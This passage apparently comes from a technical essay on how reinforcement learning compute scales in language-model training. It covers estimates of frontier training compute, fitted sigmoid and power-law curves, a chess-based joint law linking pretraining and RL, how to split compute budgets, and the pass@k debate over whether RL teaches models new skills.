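| Active parameters | 650 billion | 450 billion |
| Training tokens per active parameter | 120 | 60 |
| Number format in training | 8-bit | 16-bit |
| Utilisation when serving customers | 60 to 70% | About 40% |
| Hardware for pretraining | 50,000 H100s | 25,000 H100s |

The pretraining rule reproduces both estimates. The earlier figures give $6 \times (6.5 \times 10^{11}) \times (7.8 \times 10^{13}) \approx 3 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP, and the revised ones give $6 \times (4.5 \times 10^{11}) \times (2.7 \times 10^{13}) \approx 7 \times 10^{25}$. The smaller model and the lower number of tokens per parameter each roughly halve the estimate, for a fourfold reduction overall.

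The hardware assumptions have to be consistent with this. An H100 does 8-bit arithmetic twice as fast as 16-bit, so half as many chips working in 16-bit deliver a quarter of the operations in the same time. Nesov had assumed 8-bit training partly because Nvidia's Rubin chips strongly favour that format. The serving utilisation also had to change, because a smaller model costs less to run and the old utilisation would have given Anthropic higher profit margins than Nesov was trying to match.

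We don't know which of the earlier assumptions were wrong. Anthropic gave only one upper limit, and many combinations of size, data and number format satisfy it. Nesov's revision sensibly spreads the correction over several of these, but a model with 650 billion parameters and 35 tokens per parameter would also fit under the limit. If Anthropic meant to include Opus 4 models, the episode shows that even a careful estimate based on hardware, prices and scaling laws can be at least three times too high. The agreement between the lines of evidence was weaker support than it seemed, because the analyst had adjusted the free assumptions until they agreed.

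Outsiders who see that a company has more chips and better models may overestimate its training compute by assuming that its training runs have grown in proportion. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that Kaplan instead credits rapid algorithmic progress. According to 机器之心, Kaplan thinks that a developer could stay at the frontier without any single run exceeding $10^{26}$ FLOP. Nesov has similarly cut a forecast for the first pretraining run of a 2027 frontier model from $6 \times 10^{27}$ to about $1.5 \times 10^{27}$ FLOP.

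The limit reportedly covers both pretraining and RL, so it also sets an upper bound on RL compute, though not a lower one. With Nesov's revised $7 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP for pretraining, an Opus 4 model could have had at most about $3 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP of RL. If pretraining took $5 \times 10^{25}$, RL could have taken just as much, but if pretraining took $9.5 \times 10^{25}$, RL could have taken only $5 \times 10^{24}$. An error of less than a factor of two in the pretraining estimate can therefore change the upper bound on RL tenfold.

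### Epoch AI's forecast of RL growth

In 2025, Epoch AI concluded that if RL compute kept growing tenfold every three to five months, as it apparently had from o1 to o3, it would catch up with the total compute of the largest training runs, perhaps within a year. Growth in RL compute would then slow to about fourfold a year, the rate for training compute as a whole, and progress in reasoning models might slow too.

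The timing depends surprisingly little on the starting point. With tenfold growth every four months, the number of months needed to get from $C_0$ to a limit $C_{\max}$ is

$$t = 4 \log_{10} \frac{C_{\max}}{C_0}.$$

Starting in January 2025, RL compute would reach a limit of $10^{26}$ FLOP in about 9 months from Erdil's figure of $6 \times 10^{23}$, or in about 15 months from $2 \times 10^{22}$, the middle value for R1-Zero. This thirtyfold difference in the starting point moves the date by only six months, from autumn 2025 to spring 2026. An error of that size would distort a fit of capability against RL compute far more.

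RL grew to a large share of training in at least one case, if Digital Applied correctly reports Cursor's disclosure about Composer 1.5. Kourabi and Patel (2026), writing for the research firm SemiAnalysis in January, also said that increases in RL compute were producing major gains and that the laboratories were intensely focused on scaling it. However, the early growth rate cannot have continued for long at Anthropic. Even from the lower starting point, RL compute growing at that rate would have reached about $6 \times 10^{27}$ FLOP by November 2026, sixty times Anthropic's limit for most of its models that year.

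The first half of the forecast, that growth would slow, looks right at least for those Claude models, but the reason is less clear. Epoch AI expected available compute to limit RL, but it also warned that developers might run short of suitable problems, or that the gains might not carry over well beyond mathematics and programming. Given Anthropic's budget, a simple shortage of compute for the final run is hard to believe, although that run has to share chips with experiments and customers.

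The possible slowdown in capability growth has not appeared. Epoch AI describes the rise in the best ECI score since September 2024 as linear, and nostalgebraist finds that Anthropic's scores began rising faster in late 2025, around when RL growth should have been reaching its limit. One possible reason is better pretraining, since losses fell faster in 2026. Another is that developers learned to get more from each FLOP of RL. In an article on the cost of running reasoning models, Epoch AI judges that RL has probably become substantially more compute-efficient since o1 and o3, though it calls the data on RL scaling thin. If so, $10^{24}$ FLOP of RL produced more capability in 2026 than in 2024.

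## How capability rises with reinforcement learning on one base model

To measure the effect of RL compute alone, researchers keep the base model and the training recipe fixed, train for a long time and test the model at regular intervals.

### The sigmoid

Khatri and colleagues found that the results of such a run follow an S-curve when compute is on a logarithmic scale:

$$R = R_0 + \frac{A - R_0}{1 + (C_{\text{mid}}/C)^B}$$

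$R$ is the pass rate, the share of correct attempts, on held-out problems of the same kind as the training problems. $C$ is RL compute, measured in GPU-hours, and $R_0$ is the pass rate at the start. $A$ is the ceiling, the pass rate the run would approach if it went on forever. $C_{\text{mid}}$ is the compute at which the model has made half of the gain from $R_0$ to $A$. $B$ is the steepness of the curve, and going from a tenth of that gain to nine tenths takes $81^{1/B}$ times as much compute, which is about 10 times for $B = 1.9$ and 81 times for $B = 1$.

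Two of their runs on an 8-billion-parameter model differed only in batch size. With 768 rollouts per step, the fit gave $A = 0.610$, $B = 1.92$ and $C_{\text{mid}} = 2{,}542$ GPU-hours. With the larger batch of 2,048, it gave $A = 0.645$, $B = 1.70$ and $C_{\text{mid}} = 10{,}909$. If both runs started at a pass rate of 30% (an invented figure), the formula gives:

| GPU-hours | Smaller batch | Larger batch |
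|---|---|---|
| 2,500 | 45% | 33% |
| 10,000 | 59% | 46% |
| 20,000 | 60% | 55% |
| 50,000 | 61% | 62% |
| 100,000 | 61% | 64% |

The larger batch starts far behind and overtakes the smaller one only at a little under 40,000 GPU-hours. Anyone who compared the two at 10,000 GPU-hours would pick the wrong one for a long run. With the smaller batch, a fivefold increase in RL compute, from 20,000 to 100,000 GPU-hours, adds only about half a percentage point, so more compute can help very little if the recipe has reached its ceiling.

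### Predicting the second half of a run

The study took more than 400,000 GPU-hours, much of it to check whether the early part of a run predicts the rest. For the longest run, Khatri and colleagues fitted the curve to the results up to 50,000 GPU-hours and then kept training to 100,000, and the later results stayed close to the prediction. For Scout, the larger Llama 4 mixture of experts, a fit to the first 16,000 GPU-hours predicted the results up to 45,000.

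These fits leave out the first 1,500 GPU-hours, roughly one pass through the training problems. The pass rate rises almost linearly during that time, and less stable recipes often stall. For the longest run, the choice of data hardly changes the fitted ceiling. Starting the fit at 5,000 GPU-hours gives the same ceiling of 0.645, and using all the data up to 100,000 gives 0.655. When Khatri and colleagues repeated a shorter run three times, the fitted ceilings varied by at most 0.015 either way, and they adopted 0.02 as their margin of error. Three repeats of one recipe on one model are few to base a margin on, but the agreement is impressive for RL, which is known to be noisy.

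The curve describes only stable runs, because a sigmoid with $A$ above $R_0$ never falls and so cannot represent a run that gets worse. A recipe modelled on DeepSeek's became unstable after about 6,000 GPU-hours, as more and more rollouts hit the length limit before reaching an answer.

Pass rates on the held-out problems are also easier to predict than scores on public benchmarks, because the held-out problems come from the same collection as the training problems. With small batches, benchmark scores, which are all an outside analyst sees, stopped improving early even while the held-out pass rate kept rising.

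### How the recipe moves the ceiling

With the same base model and training problems, Khatri and colleagues raised the fitted ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61, one of the largest changes, by switching the model's final layer to more precise 32-bit arithmetic for both generating rollouts and updating the model. The precision matters because the GPUs that do these two jobs run different software, so they calculate slightly different probabilities for the same token. The update depends on the ratio of the two probabilities, and small mismatches can seriously harm training.

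The size of this effect depends on the rest of the recipe. Khatri and colleagues combined their best choices into a recipe called ScaleRL. Removing the precision fix from ScaleRL made little difference to the 8-billion-parameter model, though the fix still helped Scout. Removing the other components one at a time also left the ceilings within about 0.02 of each other. Most of these changes affected how quickly the model approached the ceiling.

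Changing the length limit, the model or the task had larger effects. These are the fitted values for several ScaleRL runs:

| Run | Ceiling $A$ | Steepness $B$ | Midpoint $C_{\text{mid}}$ (GPU-hours) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, 8 billion parameters | 0.610 | 1.92 | 2,542 |
| Longer rollouts, up to about 32,000 tokens | 0.645 | 1.89 | 11,272 |
| Scout instead of the 8-billion-parameter model | 0.710 | 1.65 | 4,242 |
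| Mathematics and code, tested on mathematics | 0.595 | 2.05 | 2,896 |
| Mathematics and code, tested on code | 0.615 | 1.09 | 1,675 |

The last two rows describe the same training run, but the slope differs between mathematics and code. Going from a tenth to nine tenths of the model's gain takes about 9 times more compute on mathematics and about 56 times more on code.

### Dividing a budget between rollouts, problems and steps

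*IsoCompute Playbook* (Cheng, Xie and colleagues, 2026) studied one part of the recipe in more detail. It measured RL compute in rollouts and examined how to divide a fixed number of them among problems per step, rollouts per problem and number of steps.

With 32 problems per step, a budget of about a million rollouts allows 4,096 steps at 8 rollouts per problem, but only 64 steps at 512. Using more rollouts per problem makes each update less noisy but leaves fewer updates.

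The experiments used about 120,000 GPU-hours on Nvidia's H200 chips and three base models with 4 to 8 billion parameters. The best number of rollouts per problem rose with the budget and then levelled off. Runs with few rollouts per problem improved quickly but stalled earlier than runs with more. On a set of easy problems, which the base model solved 30 to 60% of the time, the best number reached 512, and 2,048 did no better.

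On a hard set, which the base model solved at most about 6% of the time, the best number of rollouts per problem levelled off sooner. Many of the extra rollouts went to problems that the model never solved, so they taught it nothing. On the easy set, more rollouts mainly made the model more reliable on problems it could already solve, while on the hard set they mainly helped it solve new ones. The best number also depended on the amount of training data. With 6,000 problems, 512 rollouts per problem still helped, but with 500 problems the model overfitted at 512, and 256 worked better.

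Khatri and colleagues found that the number of rollouts per problem had almost no effect, but they tried only 8 to 32 and kept the total batch fixed. Cheng, Xie and colleagues covered a much wider range, so the two results are probably compatible.

A developer that adjusts these settings as its budget grows moves along the upper edge of many sigmoids, switching to a new one as the old one flattens. That edge can keep rising after any single run has stalled, and it probably rises more gradually than a single run does in its steep middle part. A series of released models is likely to look more like this edge than like the curve of a single run.

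### Model size and repeated problems

The broadest comparison of model sizes comes from Tan, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*. They trained Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters on mathematics problems, repeating each configuration three times. Instead of a sigmoid they fitted a power law to the error rate $L$, the share of held-out problems that the model gets wrong:

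$$\log L = -k(N)\log C + E(N), \qquad k(N) = \frac{K_{\max}}{1 + N_0/N}$$

$E(N)$ sets the height of the line for each model size $N$. The slope $k(N)$, the learning efficiency, rises with model size but never exceeds $K_{\max}$, and it reaches half of that at size $N_0$. The compute figures leave out rollout generation, an omission that affects $E$ but not $k$.

For the instruction-tuned Qwen models, the fit to each model's early training gave $K_{\max} = 0.128$ and $N_0 = 17.3$ billion. With these values, tenfold more RL compute removes about 8% of a 7-billion-parameter model's errors, 17% with 32 billion parameters and 21% with 72 billion, and would remove no more than 26% for a model of any size. At equal compute, the 32-billion-parameter model did better than the 72-billion one at first, because each training step used less compute and it could take more of them.

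A fit to the models up to 32 billion parameters predicted the efficiency of the 72-billion-parameter model well. The same formula fitted Meta's Llama 3 models with $R^2$ above 0.99, but with different constants. For the Llama models, $K_{\max}$ was 0.089, so a very large one would make at most about 19% fewer errors for each tenfold increase.

Tan and colleagues also tested whether RL needs a constant supply of new problems by keeping the total amount of training fixed and repeating smaller sets of problems more often. Using each problem up to 25 times did no noticeable harm, but at 100 times the model overfitted. A shortage of problems does not necessarily stop RL immediately, then, but it can lower the return on more compute later.

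Reinforcement learning improved scores on several mathematics benchmarks outside the training set, from school arithmetic to AIME, but barely changed scores on code and science. On a logic puzzle, some of the larger models got worse with more training.

### Where straight lines and S-curves part

The literature thus has several formulas for what looks like the same process. Besides the sigmoid and the power law, there is the straight line in the logarithm of compute. Meta reported such a line for the RL training of its model Muse Spark, according to Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*. The formulas are less opposed than they seem, because the middle of a sigmoid is nearly straight. At the midpoint its slope per tenfold increase in compute is

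$$\frac{\ln 10}{4}\,B\,(A - R_0).$$

For the smaller-batch run above, again starting from 30%, the slope is about 34 percentage points per tenfold increase in compute. Between half and twice the midpoint, a straight line with this slope stays within about 1.3 points of the sigmoid, a gap that noise in the scores could easily hide. At 10,000 GPU-hours, the line predicts 66% and the sigmoid 59%. At 100,000, the line predicts 100%, while the sigmoid reaches only 61%.

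A power law that approaches a ceiling, $R = A - D/C^B$, where $D$ is a constant, has the opposite weakness, because it agrees with the sigmoid only far above the midpoint. When Khatri and colleagues fitted this form to their longest run from 1,500 to 50,000 GPU-hours, it predicted a ceiling of 1.0, which would mean the model eventually solves everything. Starting the fit at 5,000 GPU-hours lowered the predicted ceiling to 0.74, while the sigmoid gave 0.645 from both starting points.

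Cheng, Huang and colleagues compared the line and the sigmoid. They trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model for 200 steps, fitted both formulas, and then continued to step 350, nearly doubling the compute used. Over the first 200 steps the two fits were often almost indistinguishable, and both had an average $R^2$ above 0.99. After step 200, a run trained only on mathematics followed the line more closely. A run that also included coding problems levelled off, and the sigmoid predicted it better. Predictions were reliable for mathematics and for the average over benchmarks, but much less reliable for coding and planning.

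They also offer a reason why both formulas work. In their mathematical model, RL mostly changes how often the language model uses each of the reasoning strategies it already has. The probability of using a valid strategy rises along a smooth curve, and over a short enough stretch either formula approximates it closely. If they are right, a good fit over a short range is very weak evidence about whether a ceiling is near. Shen and colleagues had this problem with their chess models. The runs were too short to determine the ceiling, so they used a straight line.

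### Ord's estimate of the return on RL compute

These experiments all used fairly small models. For frontier models, the best public evidence on the slope is a handful of OpenAI charts, from which Ord concludes that RL needs far more compute than pretraining for the same gain. The arithmetic goes as follows:

1. OpenAI's two o1 charts each cover roughly a hundredfold increase in compute. More RL compute takes accuracy on AIME from about 33% to 66%, a slope about half as steep as the rise from 20% to 80% with more answer-time compute.
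2. At half the slope, going from 20% to 80% takes twice as many tenfold increases, which is four instead of two. That is 10,000 times more RL compute. (Using the 33-point rise exactly gives about 4,300, so Ord has rounded up.)
3. OpenAI's later chart for o3 supports this, with a rise from about 26% to 88% over a 10,000-fold increase.
4. Tenfold more RL should therefore be worth about three times more answer-time compute. OpenAI's charts show o3 matching o1 with about a third of the tokens, as expected if o3 had ten times the RL.
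5. Two earlier studies, one of them on board games, suggest that 100 times more training compute is worth about 1,000 times more answer-time compute.
6. By the rule in step 2, 1,000 times more answer-time compute is worth 1,000,000 times more RL. So 100 times more pretraining is worth a millionfold increase in RL.

Each GPT model up to GPT-4 used roughly 100 times as much pretraining compute as the one before it. In the formula $S = a + b\log C_{\text{pre}} + c\log C_{\text{RL}}$, Ord's result amounts to $b = 3c$.

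Ord accepts that RL has so far improved models with little extra compute. If o1's RL used 1% as much compute as pretraining and o3's used 10%, the tenfold increase raised total training compute by only about 9%. Once RL uses as much compute as pretraining, which a chart from xAI suggests was already true of Grok 4, another tenfold increase in RL multiplies the total by 5.5. In November 2025, Ord expected perhaps one or two more jumps from scaling RL while it still added little to total compute. Scores kept rising in 2026, but pretraining improved as well, so the higher scores do not tell us much about the slope of the RL curve.

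Steps 1 to 4 look sound for OpenAI's models on AIME. Step 5 is much weaker, because nobody has shown that an exchange rate from board games and other older systems holds for reasoning models. The final figure is also very sensitive to that rate. If 100 times more training compute were equivalent to only 100 times more answer-time compute, the figure would fall from a million to 10,000.

The cause of the shallow slope is also disputed. In an earlier essay, *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), Ord blames the single reward per rollout, and estimates that RL gives the model less than a ten-thousandth as much information per FLOP as pretraining does. But a constant penalty would shift the curve to the right on a logarithmic compute axis without changing its slope. The slope becomes shallower only if RL gets less efficient as training goes on.

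Growing rollouts would have that effect. In DeepSeek's R1-Zero run, the average answer grew roughly in proportion to the number of steps, from about 500 tokens to about 9,000 over 8,000 steps. If length grows in proportion to the number of steps $M$, total compute grows as $M^2$, and 100 times more compute pays for only 10 times more steps. A score that rises with the logarithm of the number of steps then has half the slope against compute:

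$$S = a + s\log M = a + \frac{s}{2}\log C_{\text{RL}} + \text{constant}$$

Ord has accepted that this could be part of the explanation. It would account for a factor of 2 in the slope, leaving 1.5 of the original 3 unexplained. A developer could recover some of that factor of 2 by controlling the length of rollouts, although longer reasoning is also part of why the model improves.

Overfitting may account for some of the rest. Early on, RL compute was cheap and good tasks were scarce, so developers probably increased compute faster than data. As RL gets more expensive, it makes sense to spend more on tasks, which should improve the slope. One critic guesses that RL needs 1.5 to 2 times as many tenfold increases in compute as pretraining for the same gain, while Ord's guess is 3 times as many. By the critic's guess, matching the gain from 100 times more pretraining compute would still take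 1,000 to 10,000 times more RL compute. Ord's figure is at least 100 times higher.

Another objection is that exchange rates between kinds of compute miss much of the purpose of RL. More thinking time helps a model without RL training only up to a limit, and RL raises that limit. Some skills may be out of reach without RL at any practical number of tokens. OpenAI's charts do not show how large these effects are.

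### What an outsider can borrow from these curves

If OpenAI's chart is treated as a sigmoid with a floor of 0% and a ceiling of 100%, the rise from 20% to 80% over a 10,000-fold increase in compute implies a steepness $B$ of about 0.3. The standard run of Khatri and colleagues had a steepness of 1.92 and covered the same share of its total gain with about a fourfold increase in compute. The comparison is rough because OpenAI's curve shows a public benchmark, while Khatri and colleagues used problems held out from training and started from a model that had already learned to reason from examples. Still, an analyst who used one curve's slope to predict the other would misjudge the compute needed for that rise by a factor of thousands.

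The general shape of the curve is much safer to borrow than its slope or ceiling. Several groups have found that, within one recipe and one kind of task, scores rise smoothly with the logarithm of RL compute, often in a nearly straight line over part of the range, and that stable runs can level off towards a ceiling. Estimates of the slope and ceiling have to come from the developer's own models, because both change with the recipe, the base model and the task.

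Released models provide too little data to fit the full sigmoid, which has four unknowns for every base model and recipe, because a developer usually releases only one finished model from each run. A straight line with a free slope $c$ is the practical choice. The slope will combine the effects of more compute and better recipes, since developers change both between releases. Forecasts from such a line should not go far beyond the largest RL compute in the data. In the test by Cheng, Huang and colleagues, one of two runs bent away from the line before its compute doubled, even though they knew the compute exactly and never changed the recipe.

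## How pretraining changes the return on reinforcement learning

The additive formula $S = a + b\log C_{\text{pre}} + c\log C_{\text{RL}}$ gives every base model the same return on RL, $c$ points for each tenfold increase in RL compute. If stronger base models gain more, a single $c$ fitted to several generations will be too high for the early models and too low for the late ones. To check this, researchers need to take base models with different amounts of pretraining and apply a range of RL compute to each. That is too expensive with frontier models, so the most thorough test so far used small models that play chess.

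### Varying both stages in chess

Shen and colleagues reproduced the usual stages of language-model training at small scale. They pretrained models with 5 million to 1 billion parameters to predict moves in human chess games from Lichess, using up to about 50 billion tokens. Each move takes four tokens, drawn from a vocabulary of 81.

Next they fine-tuned the models on chess puzzles with written-out reasoning. The reasoning, which contains no English, lists possible continuations sampled from a pretrained model and ends with the best one. Finally, they trained the models with RL on about 62,000 puzzles that each have one correct line of play. A model earned a reward of 1 if it found every move in the line and 0 otherwise.

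The RL experiments covered 36 combinations of model size and pretraining compute, with four sizes (20, 50, 200 and 680 million parameters) and 8 to 11 levels of compute for each size. Every model went through the same fine-tuning recipe and then 1,000 to 5,000 steps of RL. Chess suits this kind of study because even small models can solve some puzzles, so the effect of extra compute is visible. A chess program can also rate every legal move, so researchers can see how training changes a model's choices.

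### The joint law

Most of the chess runs were too short to locate the ceiling of a sigmoid, so Shen and colleagues fitted its tangent instead, a straight line in the logarithm of RL compute. For each run they fitted the score at a reference amount of RL compute, $C_{\text{ref}} = 10^{20}$ FLOP, and the slope, which is the gain from ten times more RL. They then predicted both numbers from pretraining:

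$$R = f(L) + g(N,D)\,\big(\log_{10} C_{\text{RL}} - \log_{10} C_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

$R$ is the share of puzzles the model solves at the first attempt, $L$ is its pretraining loss, $N$ its number of parameters and $D$ its number of pretraining tokens. The fit uses puzzles of intermediate difficulty, on which none of the models was close to a perfect score. The two functions are

$$f(L) = 0.0314 + 129.85\,e^{-12.85L}, \qquad g(N,D) = g_0 + 0.017\log_{10} D + 0.01\log_{10} N.$$

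The coefficients in $g$ are rounded averages from four refits, each leaving out one model size. The paper does not report the constant $g_0$, but it cancels when we compare two models.

Suppose two models of the same size have losses of 0.55 and 0.50 (invented figures), and the second was pretrained on ten times as much text. At $10^{20}$ FLOP of RL, $f$ predicts that they solve 14.2% and 24.2% of the puzzles, a gap of 10 points. The second model's slope is steeper by 0.017, so the predicted gap grows by 1.7 points with each tenfold increase in RL compute. It is 6.6 points at $10^{18}$ FLOP and 3.2 points at $10^{16}$. If the effects of pretraining and RL compute were additive, the gap would be 10 points at every amount of RL compute.

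Shen and colleagues also fitted the score before RL, as $R_0 = 14.62 \times 10^{-4.30L}$. This fit is looser, but with it we can work out how much each model gains:

| | Loss of 0.55 | Loss of 0.50 |
|---|---|---|
| Score before RL | 6.3% | 10.4% |
| Score after $10^{20}$ FLOP of RL | 14.2% | 24.2% |
| Gain in percentage points | 7.9 | 13.8 |
| Gain in log-odds | 0.90 | 1.02 |

The same RL compute raises the better base model's score by 1.7 times as many percentage points as the weaker model's. In log-odds, a scale that straightens the S-shaped curve of benchmark scores, its gain is only about 13% larger. Most of the interaction between pretraining and RL in this example therefore comes from measuring in percentages, since both models are near the bottom of the S, where the curve is getting steeper. This explanation also fits the results on easier puzzles, where the best-pretrained models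 had small slopes because they had few unsolved puzzles left.

The gain from RL probably still depends somewhat on pretraining when measured in log-odds, which is a fairer scale. Shen and colleagues ran RL on the 20-million-parameter models long enough to fit the full sigmoid. The fitted ceilings ranged from 12% to 47% and were generally higher for better-pretrained models. Before RL, the ten models of this size solved between 3.0% and 10.6% of a similar set of puzzles, according to *Chess-SFT-Models*, the pavelslab-nyu page where the research group distributes them. In log-odds, the gap between the worst and best model is about 1.3 before RL and 1.9 at the ceiling. This comparison is rough because the two sets of puzzles may not match exactly.

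### How well the law predicts

In these experiments, models with lower pretraining loss tended to score higher after RL at every amount of RL compute. The relationship got stronger as RL compute increased, with a rank correlation of −0.93 at $10^{16}$ FLOP and −0.99 at $10^{20}$. The slope was harder to predict. Its correlation with the logarithm of pretraining tokens was 0.84, and model size had a weaker effect.

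Shen and colleagues tested the law by leaving out one run at a time, refitting $f$ and $g$ on the other 35, and predicting the missing curve. The typical error was 1.0 percentage point when they used the run's measured pretraining loss and 1.9 points when they predicted the loss from $N$ and $D$. The law predicted the height of a run's curve better than its shape. With predicted losses, the median $R^2$ within a run was −0.86, so a flat line at the run's own average would usually have fitted better. Some curves were nearly flat, and for those even small errors give a very negative $R^2$.

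Leaving all the runs of one model size out of the fit is a closer test of forecasting. The error was 1.3 to 1.7 points for the three smaller sizes but 4.8 points for the 680-million-parameter models, which were larger than any left in the fit. An analyst predicting a developer's next model usually also has to extrapolate to a model larger than any in the fit.

The same pattern appears in one experiment on text. Shen and colleagues pretrained a language model with about 1 billion parameters on mostly mathematical text and saved 14 versions of it between 10 billion and 200 billion tokens. They gave each version the same fine-tuning, followed by RL on mathematics problems. Lower loss predicted a higher score after RL, and the slope rose almost linearly with the logarithm of pretraining tokens. The experiment used only one model size, so it doesn't test the $N$ term in $g$.

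Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026), in *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, trained a 1-billion-parameter model on 50 billion tokens and ran RL directly on versions saved along the way. After 4 billion tokens (4 per parameter, where 20 is usual), RL already raised accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, from about 2% to 18%. The results for these early versions leave out some repeat runs in which RL failed to improve the model at all.

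On harder problems, RL from the base model worked less well, so Bansal and colleagues tried two remedies. One was a larger model, with 4 billion parameters, pretrained on the same text. It scored higher before and after RL but gained no more from RL than the small model did. The other was to add 10 billion tokens of math-rich text to the small model's pretraining, which substantially increased its gain from RL. This agrees with the chess result that data affects the slope more than model size does. But the extra text was better suited to the test, so its content may have mattered more than its amount. Outsiders could not detect such a change in content from a developer's total pretraining compute.

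A gap in pretraining can also limit what RL achieves. *Can Large Language Models Develop Strategic Reasoning?* (2025) describes general-purpose language models that learned chess through RL, with a separate chess network grading their moves. All of them levelled off far below expert play, apparently because they had learned too little about chess in pretraining.

The numbers in the chess law are unlikely to carry over to frontier models. Shen and colleagues trained no model with much more than a billion parameters, and chess has exact rules, a tiny vocabulary and puzzles with a single right answer. Ten times as much data also cuts the data term in the Chinchilla formula by a factor of about 4.8 for chess, compared with 1.9 for ordinary text. Because the law is a tangent to a sigmoid, it holds only over the range of RL compute in the experiments.

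Nobody appears to have published a comparable law for large language models. The direction of the effect is better supported than its size, since it appears in chess and in two separate studies of mathematics.

### The best split of a fixed budget

A law with both inputs also says how to divide a budget between them. Under the additive formula, if a fraction $x$ of total compute goes to RL, the score varies as $b\log(1-x) + c\log x$. This is highest when

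$$x = \frac{c}{b+c},$$

which does not depend on the size of the budget. Using Ord's estimate that $b$ is three times $c$, the best share for RL would be 25% for a small developer and a large one alike.

In chess, the best share of compute to devote to RL grew with the total compute budget. For the 20-million-parameter model, RL's share in the best result at each budget rose from 5% to 32%. At small budgets, starting RL earlier did not make up for a weaker base model, while at larger budgets extra pretraining brought diminishing returns.

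Shen and colleagues then used the fitted law to compare combinations they had not trained, covering 13 model sizes and about 400 ways to split each budget between pretraining and RL. The best share for RL was about 20% at the budget where a 50-million-parameter model became the best choice, and about 28% at the budget where a 680-million-parameter model did. By the reasoning above, ten times more pretraining compute was worth about 4 times as much as ten times more RL compute at the lower budget, and 2.6 times as much at the higher one.

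The predicted score is nearly flat around the best split, so these percentages are imprecise, although Shen and colleagues still found the upward trend after allowing for this. A developer can miss the best split by some margin and lose little, so an analyst can't estimate a developer's RL compute by assuming that the developer chose the best split.

A more theoretical study gives a reason to doubt that RL's best share of compute keeps rising. *An Analytical Model of Compute-limited Multistage Training Pipelines* (Patel, Confavreux and colleagues, 2026) mathematically analyzes a very simple learner that goes through pretraining, supervised fine-tuning and RL. As the total compute budget grew, the best share for RL first rose and then fell. Pretraining took the largest share throughout.

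The difference probably comes from how the two studies treated fine-tuning. In the simple model, the learner makes a series of yes-or-no decisions and earns a reward only if all of them are right. If each decision has a probability $P$ of being right, an attempt with $n$ decisions succeeds with probability $P^n$. A learner that guesses at random on six decisions succeeds in only 1.6% of attempts, so RL makes little progress at first. Fine-tuning avoids this slow phase because it corrects each decision separately. Longer fine-tuning also raises the level that RL eventually reaches, so at larger budgets it takes compute away from RL. The chess experiments used a fixed fine-tuning recipe, so compute could not shift from RL to longer fine-tuning. The simple model has only one layer and is weak evidence about real language models, but developers do choose how much to fine-tune, and a forecast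 based on the chess trend would not account for that choice.

In *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?*, Wilhelm (2026) points out that developers also have to divide the RL budget itself among model size, rollouts, updates and grading. Wilhelm recommends that papers report this division as well as the total.

### Does RL sharpen old skills or create new ones?

Views differ on whether RL can teach a base model new skills or only makes it more reliable at solving problems it could already solve occasionally. The answer partly determines how much RL can improve the model. If RL only improves reliability, the range of problems the base model can ever solve sets a limit, and only better pretraining or distillation can raise it.

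Researchers usually test this with pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in $k$ attempts. Pass@1 is ordinary accuracy. To estimate pass@k, they sample $n$ answers to each problem, count the number $m$ that are correct, and average

$$1 - \binom{n-m}{k}\bigg/\binom{n}{k}$$

over all problems. The fraction is the probability that $k$ answers picked at random from the $n$ are all wrong. For a problem with 2 correct answers out of 256, pass@1 is 0.8%, pass@16 is 12% and pass@256 is 100%.

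A model's pass@k depends on how its successes are spread across problems as well as on its pass@1. Before RL, one of the 20-million-parameter chess models had a pass@1 of 7.0%. If every attempt at every puzzle had a 7% chance of success, the model would have solved 69% of the puzzles within 16 attempts. It solved 37%, because its successes were concentrated on some puzzles and it had almost no chance of solving others.

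The best-known evidence for sharpening comes from Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. They compared models before and after RL on mathematics, programming and visual problems. These are their results for Qwen2.5-7B, a base model with 7 billion parameters, on competition mathematics problems held out from training:

| RL steps | Pass@1 | Pass@256 |
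|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

RL nearly tripled the model's accuracy but reduced the share of problems it could solve within 256 attempts. On the 30 problems of the 2024 AIME papers, a 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 at least once, while its RL-trained version solved 19, all of which the base model had also solved. By contrast, a model distilled from the stronger DeepSeek-R1, by training on its reasoning, outperformed its own base model however many attempts each had.

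Some correct answers could be lucky guesses. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so random guessing would hit the right one within 1,024 attempts about 64% of the time. Yue and colleagues therefore read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems. For most of these that the base model had solved, they found at least one valid solution. The pattern was the same in programming, where a guess is very unlikely to pass all the tests.

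The experiments used fairly short RL runs on models with at most 32 billion parameters, and Yue and colleagues left open whether much more RL would change the result. Even if RL only sharpens abilities the base model already has, there is a lot of room for improvement, since the trained model's pass@1 after 450 steps was still about 40 points below the base model's pass@256.

Other experiments have found that RL can teach a model new skills. *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) reports families of problems that the base model failed in every attempt. After training that first gave partial credit and later rewarded only full solutions, the model jumped suddenly from failure to mastery. On easier problems, or with weaker training setups, RL mostly made the model more likely to produce solutions it could already find.

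Much of the dispute is about whether RL can teach a model to combine skills it already has. In *OMEGA* (2025), models that learned two mathematical skills separately through RL usually still failed on problems that needed both. Training on combined problems works better. *Composition-RL* (2026) added problems with two linked parts to RL training and tested the models on problems with three. A 4-billion-parameter model trained this way scored 69%, compared with 40% after RL on ordinary problems, and a 30-billion-parameter model scored 78% instead of 58%. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) found that practising combined tasks also improved the separate skills, but that practising the skills separately may not be enough.

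A model may also need some prior experience of combining skills. In *Select and Improve* (2026), RL extended a model's ability to chain steps together only if the earlier fine-tuning had included some two-part examples. Without them, RL brought no improvement, even though the model knew the individual steps. This conflicts with Yuan and colleagues' earlier finding that RL could teach models to combine skills they already had.

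Pass@k can also fail to measure some of what a model learns. In *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, Park, Kaur and Arora (2025) studied a number game in which a model combines given numbers to reach a target. They tracked the structure of its solutions and found that the model learned through RL to reuse partial solutions in arrangements it had not seen in training.

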